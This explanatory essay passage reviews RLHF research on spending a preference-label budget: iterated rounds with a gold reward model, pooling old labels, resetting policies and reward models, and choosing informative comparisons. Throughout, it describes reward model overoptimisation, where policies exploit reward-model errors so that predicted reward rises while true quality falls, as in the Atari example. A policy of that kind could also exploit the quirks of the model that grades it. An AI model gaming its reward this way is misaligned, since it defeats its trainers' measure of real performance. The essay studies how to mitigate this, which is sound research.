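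Which model wrote the answers also matters. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a Mistral model with DPO and found that comparing answers from a much stronger model worked better than comparing the policy's own. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already learned to follow instructions, the policy's own answers worked better. Under DPO, the policy learns directly from the preferred answers, so their quality matters. A separate reward model mainly has to be accurate on what the policy writes, which strengthens the case for labeling the policy's own outputs.

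### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The team then trained a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, for five passes over the labels, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and compared three choices.

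| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | All of them |
| Reward models that score outputs | The latest one, the mean or lowest score across rounds, or one model with averaged weights | The latest one, trained on all labels |
| Starting point for the policy | The supervised model, the latest policy, or a point in between | The supervised model |

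The supervised model is the policy before any reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example answers.

Pooling all the labels gave the highest gold reward, and the advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 labels. That reward model had no more labels than the first one and was trained for the same number of passes, so the improvement must have come mainly from having labels on more relevant answers.

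The old labels seem to have helped mostly by adding more data, because a fixed-size sample from all four rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. But pooling also increased the amount of training. Five passes over 4,000 labels in batches of 32 take 625 updates, compared with about 156 for 1,000 labels. Wolf and colleagues didn't train a reward model for 20 passes on the latest round alone, which would have shown whether extra passes could replace the old labels. They also didn't collect 4,000 labels at once on the supervised model's answers, so it is unclear how much it helps to collect labels over four small rounds instead of one large one.

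Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This is partly expected with pooling, since the second round doubles the dataset while the fourth enlarges it by only a third. The early gains may also be unusually large. Gao and colleagues' reward models would have learned very little from the first round's 1,000 labels, so a team that starts with 100,000 might see less improvement.

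The rounds are not guaranteed to settle. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. In RLHF, a reward model would be stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it produced the same reward model. The theorem guarantees steady progress toward such a model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs, but reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behavior.

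Reusing the old reward models worked less well than reusing their labels. At 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of the reward models from all rounds gave no clear improvement over using the latest one alone. This roughly tests an ensemble whose members have separate labels, although here the labels also came from different policies. At 160 million parameters, mean and worst-case scoring improved substantially, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling the labels. Splitting the labels between reward models may therefore do less harm when the models are larger.

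### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the supervised model was the safest choice because each policy began without the flaws the previous one had learned. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, with a sample of labels from all rounds, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had overoptimized early and its outputs had become less varied, so later training had little variety to learn from.

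They also tried starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy:

new start = (1 − η) · old start + η · latest policy

The formula applies to the networks' weights, and η sets how much of the last round's progress to keep. Gold reward improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the method couldn't fix the most overoptimized runs.

Starting over discards everything the policy learned in earlier rounds, both harmful and useful, so each round has to relearn the useful part. If 6,000 steps aren't enough to reach the best policy, more rounds of 6,000 steps from the same starting point may not reach it either. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the intermediate starting point might catch up over more rounds, but they didn't test this.

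Starting over also makes the old labels more useful. A restarted policy first writes answers like those from the first round, so its reward model has to be accurate on early outputs as well as late ones. McKinney and colleagues found that reward models fitted alongside one policy could fail to train a new policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an earlier example from Atari, in which researchers froze the reward model from their best run and used it to train an agent from scratch. The predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. Pooling the labels should reduce this risk, although a new policy can still find errors in the reward model that no earlier policy found.

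### Keeping the labels and discarding the weights

Wolf and colleagues also started each reward model from the same pretrained weights, with a new random final layer. This resembles a reset in deep reinforcement learning. There is more reason to reset here than with a fixed set of labels, because each new reward model trains on more labels than the last.

When the reward model is restarted each round, the total number of passes over a label also overstates how often any one model trained on it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained a reward model at the start of the run and retrained it 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and making a single pass over all the labels collected so far. The oldest labels went through 20 passes in total, but each reward model trained on them only once. A model that kept its weights throughout would have trained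 on them 20 times and had more opportunity to memorize them.

Restarting the reward model on the pooled labels takes more computation. If the labels arrived in 20 equal batches, the 20 reward models would process 210 batches in total, whereas a single model trained once on each new batch would process 20. Restarting plausibly protects against memorization, but neither study measured this by comparing it with continuing to train the old model on the pooled labels.

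Researchers have also reset language model policies within a single training run. They move the weights back toward the starting model, because moving them toward random values would destroy the model's language ability.

Elastic Reset (2023) keeps a running average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it resets the policy to that average, then resets the average to the starting model. Since the average lags behind the policy, each reset undoes some of the recent drift without losing all the progress. The policy recovered quickly after resets and reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method beat the alternatives on a small translation benchmark and on a task that rewarded positive film reviews, and it improved a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that answers technical questions.

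In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought the replay experiments closer to preference training. They first repeated the heavy priming test with DPO, updating a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch of math comparisons before training it on the rest. Its math performance never recovered. The model may have lost some of its ability to learn, as the team argues. But DPO's loss keeps pushing the model away from its reference, so 200 updates on the same few pairs could also have moved it too far for ordinary training to bring it back.

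Their method trains on each batch of prompts several times. For each replay, the policy generates new answers, a reward model selects the best and worst, and the algorithm mixes these pairs with the original data. Before each update, the algorithm moves some of the policy's weights partway back to their initial values. The table shows how accuracy on two math tests depended on which weights were reset and how far.

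| Reset before each replay | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 36.1% |
| Attention output layers, halfway back | 43.0% | 37.9% |
| Attention output layers, all the way back | 38.3% | 35.3% |
| All layers, halfway back | 37.8% | 36.5% |

The starting model scored 37.7% and 35.1%, so the harsher resets erased most of the gains from training. The best reset scored less than two points higher than no reset. Two, three or five replays per batch worked better than one, but ten made performance worse even with resets.

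A stronger KL penalty may provide much of the replay method's benefit. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO with a strong penalty averaged 39.6% across six math tests, while the replay method averaged 39.9%. This 0.3-point gap means little, because the paper elsewhere gives an average of 37.95% for what appears to be the same replay setup. Nearly all the difference between the two replay averages comes from two small competition tests. The replays also reuse prompts and a reward model more than they reuse human labels, so they are weak evidence that resets make extra passes over labels safe.

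"Reset" can also mean moving the reference policy forward. *ARMOR* (2026), a method for stabilizing reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, draws some of its training samples from an older copy of the policy, called the anchor. Updating the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than leaving it unchanged. The method also improved a policy that had already deteriorated, but it worked much better when started from that policy's best checkpoint. This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that early overoptimization is hard to undo. Moving the reference is riskier with a learned reward, because a KL penalty measured from the new reference no longer counts earlier drift.

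### Choosing which answers to compare

Teams can also get more from their budget by choosing what to label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 simulated labels. They compared four algorithms:

1. Offline RLHF collects every label on the starting policy's answers, then trains a reward model and a policy.
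2. Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels at a time on the latest policy's answers. After each period, it retrains the reward model and the policy from their original weights, using all the labels so far.
3. Online RLHF updates the existing reward model and policy after every 64 labels, without restarting either.
4. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but also chooses the pairs of answers that should be most informative.

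For the fourth algorithm, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Each small network predicts the probability that one answer in a pair will be preferred, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most.

Variation between predictions distinguishes uncertainty about which answer is better from a near tie. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the two answers are probably about equally good, and another label would add little information. If half of the networks say 10% and half say 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth. For one prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and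 "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

Each of the 100 members combines a trained network with a fixed random one to reduce confident agreement about unfamiliar answers. The random networks give the members different initial predictions, and training makes those predictions converge mainly where there are labels. Mistaken agreement also does less harm here than in an ensemble that scores outputs for the policy, because the only immediate effect is a missed chance to ask a useful question.

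The online algorithms also needed a fix for a sudden loss of performance, which earlier methods had suffered after some number of batches. If p is the predicted probability that an answer beats its partner, the policy update for that answer is proportional to

p − 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small positive number that the team calls an affirmative nudge. With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, for example, the signal is +0.35 for the likely winner and −0.25 for the likely loser. Without the nudge, the two signals would be +0.3 and −0.3.

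The nudge prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate, but the paper doesn't explain why. If the algorithm sampled answers from the policy's full distribution and used them all, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average. But it samples each word from the five most likely options and favors pairs with extreme scores. The nudge therefore probably stops some probability from moving from plausible text to answers nobody has compared. That shift was also a problem for DPO.

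### A tenfold measurement and a thousandfold forecast

Asghari and colleagues found that information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. They compared the methods by their win rates against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. At $1.30 per label, the labels would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000.

The much larger figure in the paper, a thousandfold gain with a million labels, is a forecast. The team fitted a curve to the results of each algorithm:

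win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that differ between algorithms. The gain grows from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The forecast also assumes that the offline curve still holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the team used.

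The tenfold gain also has limits, because a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the labels instead of people. The model had been trained on real human feedback, and the team sampled the labels from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made them realistically noisy. But the same model was also used to determine the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would appear to have improved.

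Human labelers would also slow the method down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 updates. If a vendor delivered one batch a week, the process would take about six years. A team could use larger batches, but it would then choose many questions before learning from the answers to the others.

The most efficient algorithm hardly reused its labels. Its main reward model made one update on each batch and kept its weights throughout, which suggests that a reward model doesn't need restarts when it uses each label only once. The offline reward model also made a single pass, so the experiment doesn't show how much a second pass would have narrowed the gap.

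### When exploration asks the wrong question

Seeking out uncertainty doesn't guarantee useful labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where A has a true reward of 1 and B and C have 0. Some algorithms favor answers whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain. If A is the baseline and the early comparisons don't include it, both B and C look promising. An algorithm that draws both answers from its current policy then keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A.

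Li and Yan proved that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying well below the best policy for about

e^(R/β) / 2

rounds, where R is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With R/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new answers with the reference policy's isn't a reliable solution either. If the reference answers are poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and the labels don't show which new answers are best.

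Their own algorithm compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the baseline improves along with the policy. They proved that it avoids the exponential delay, but only when the policy chooses from a fixed set of answers. A language model can write far too many answers for the guarantee to be directly useful.

Old labels can help a team decide what to ask next. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represents each comparison by the difference between the two answers' internal features in a language model. The method encourages the policy to explore differences that past comparisons have covered poorly. In the simplest case, uncertainty about a feature is proportional to 1/√(1 + n) after n comparisons between answers that differ only in that feature. After 99 such comparisons,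 the uncertainty is a tenth of its original size, so the next label is more useful elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that this method consistently outperformed several other exploration methods.

### Spending a fixed label budget

A team that can afford 20,000 labels has three main ways to get more from them.

| Method | Best evidence of benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| More passes over each label | A second pass added up to 3.5 points on RewardBench 2 | Can memorize noise, and harmful at high learning rates |
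| Pooling labels from earlier rounds | Higher gold reward than the latest 1,000 labels alone | Little further gain after about three rounds |
| Choosing new comparisons | Fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000 | Simulated feedback and very frequent updates |

These results come from different models and measures, and no experiment compared all three methods on the same budget. Still, the gains differ enough in size to suggest an order of priority. In Gao and colleagues' test, three extra passes were worth only about 10% to 20% more labels, while collecting and choosing labels during training was worth ten times as many labels. Even if that factor fell to three with human labelers, the gain would be much larger than the gain seen so far from extra passes on comparison data.

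Pooling old and new labels requires only more computation, so there is little reason to discard old labels unless the task or the labeling instructions have changed. To combine the methods, a team could buy 5,000 labels in each of four rounds for the pairs on which its reward models disagree most, then retrain from the base model on all the labels collected so far. At each round, it could compare one pass over the data with two, since the best number may change as the dataset grows.

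Active selection complicates that last comparison because it picks the pairs that are hardest for the reward model. The model's accuracy on them will therefore look worse than its accuracy on ordinary outputs from the same policy. To get a fair estimate, the team should set aside perhaps 500 labels per round for randomly chosen pairs from the latest policy and keep them out of training. Across four rounds, that would use a tenth of the budget.
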